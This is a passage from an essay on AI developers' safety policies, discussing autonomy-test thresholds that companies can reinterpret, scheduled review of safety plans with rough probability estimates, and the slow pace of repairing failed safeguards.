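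The observation should also be hard to explain away. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model as showing early signs of autonomy if it completed at least half of a list of tasks. But if a model passed, the company could decide that the test had been too cautious and write another. That is sometimes the right decision, since early tests are often poor, but it would be more convincing coming from someone who wouldn't lose money if training stopped.

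A plan also needs a review date, because no list of assumptions will include the ones people don't know they are making. Kaliaperumal's history contains about four changes of dominant method in eight years, or one every two years. If such changes came at random, the chance of at least one between reviews would be 22% with reviews every six months and 78% with reviews every three years. After a change, an outdated plan would stay in force for an average of three months with six-monthly reviews and a year and a half with reviews every three years. These figures are only a starting point, because real changes don't come at random and may come faster if AI does more of the research.

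A problem found at a review can take a long time to fix. Karnofsky began pushing for the changes in version 3.0 in February 2025, and they took effect a year later. A developer can't safely carry on for a year with a safeguard that it knows has stopped working. It could suspend only the activity that depended on the failed assumption, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its long-running model from staff, and rewrite the rest of the plan more slowly.
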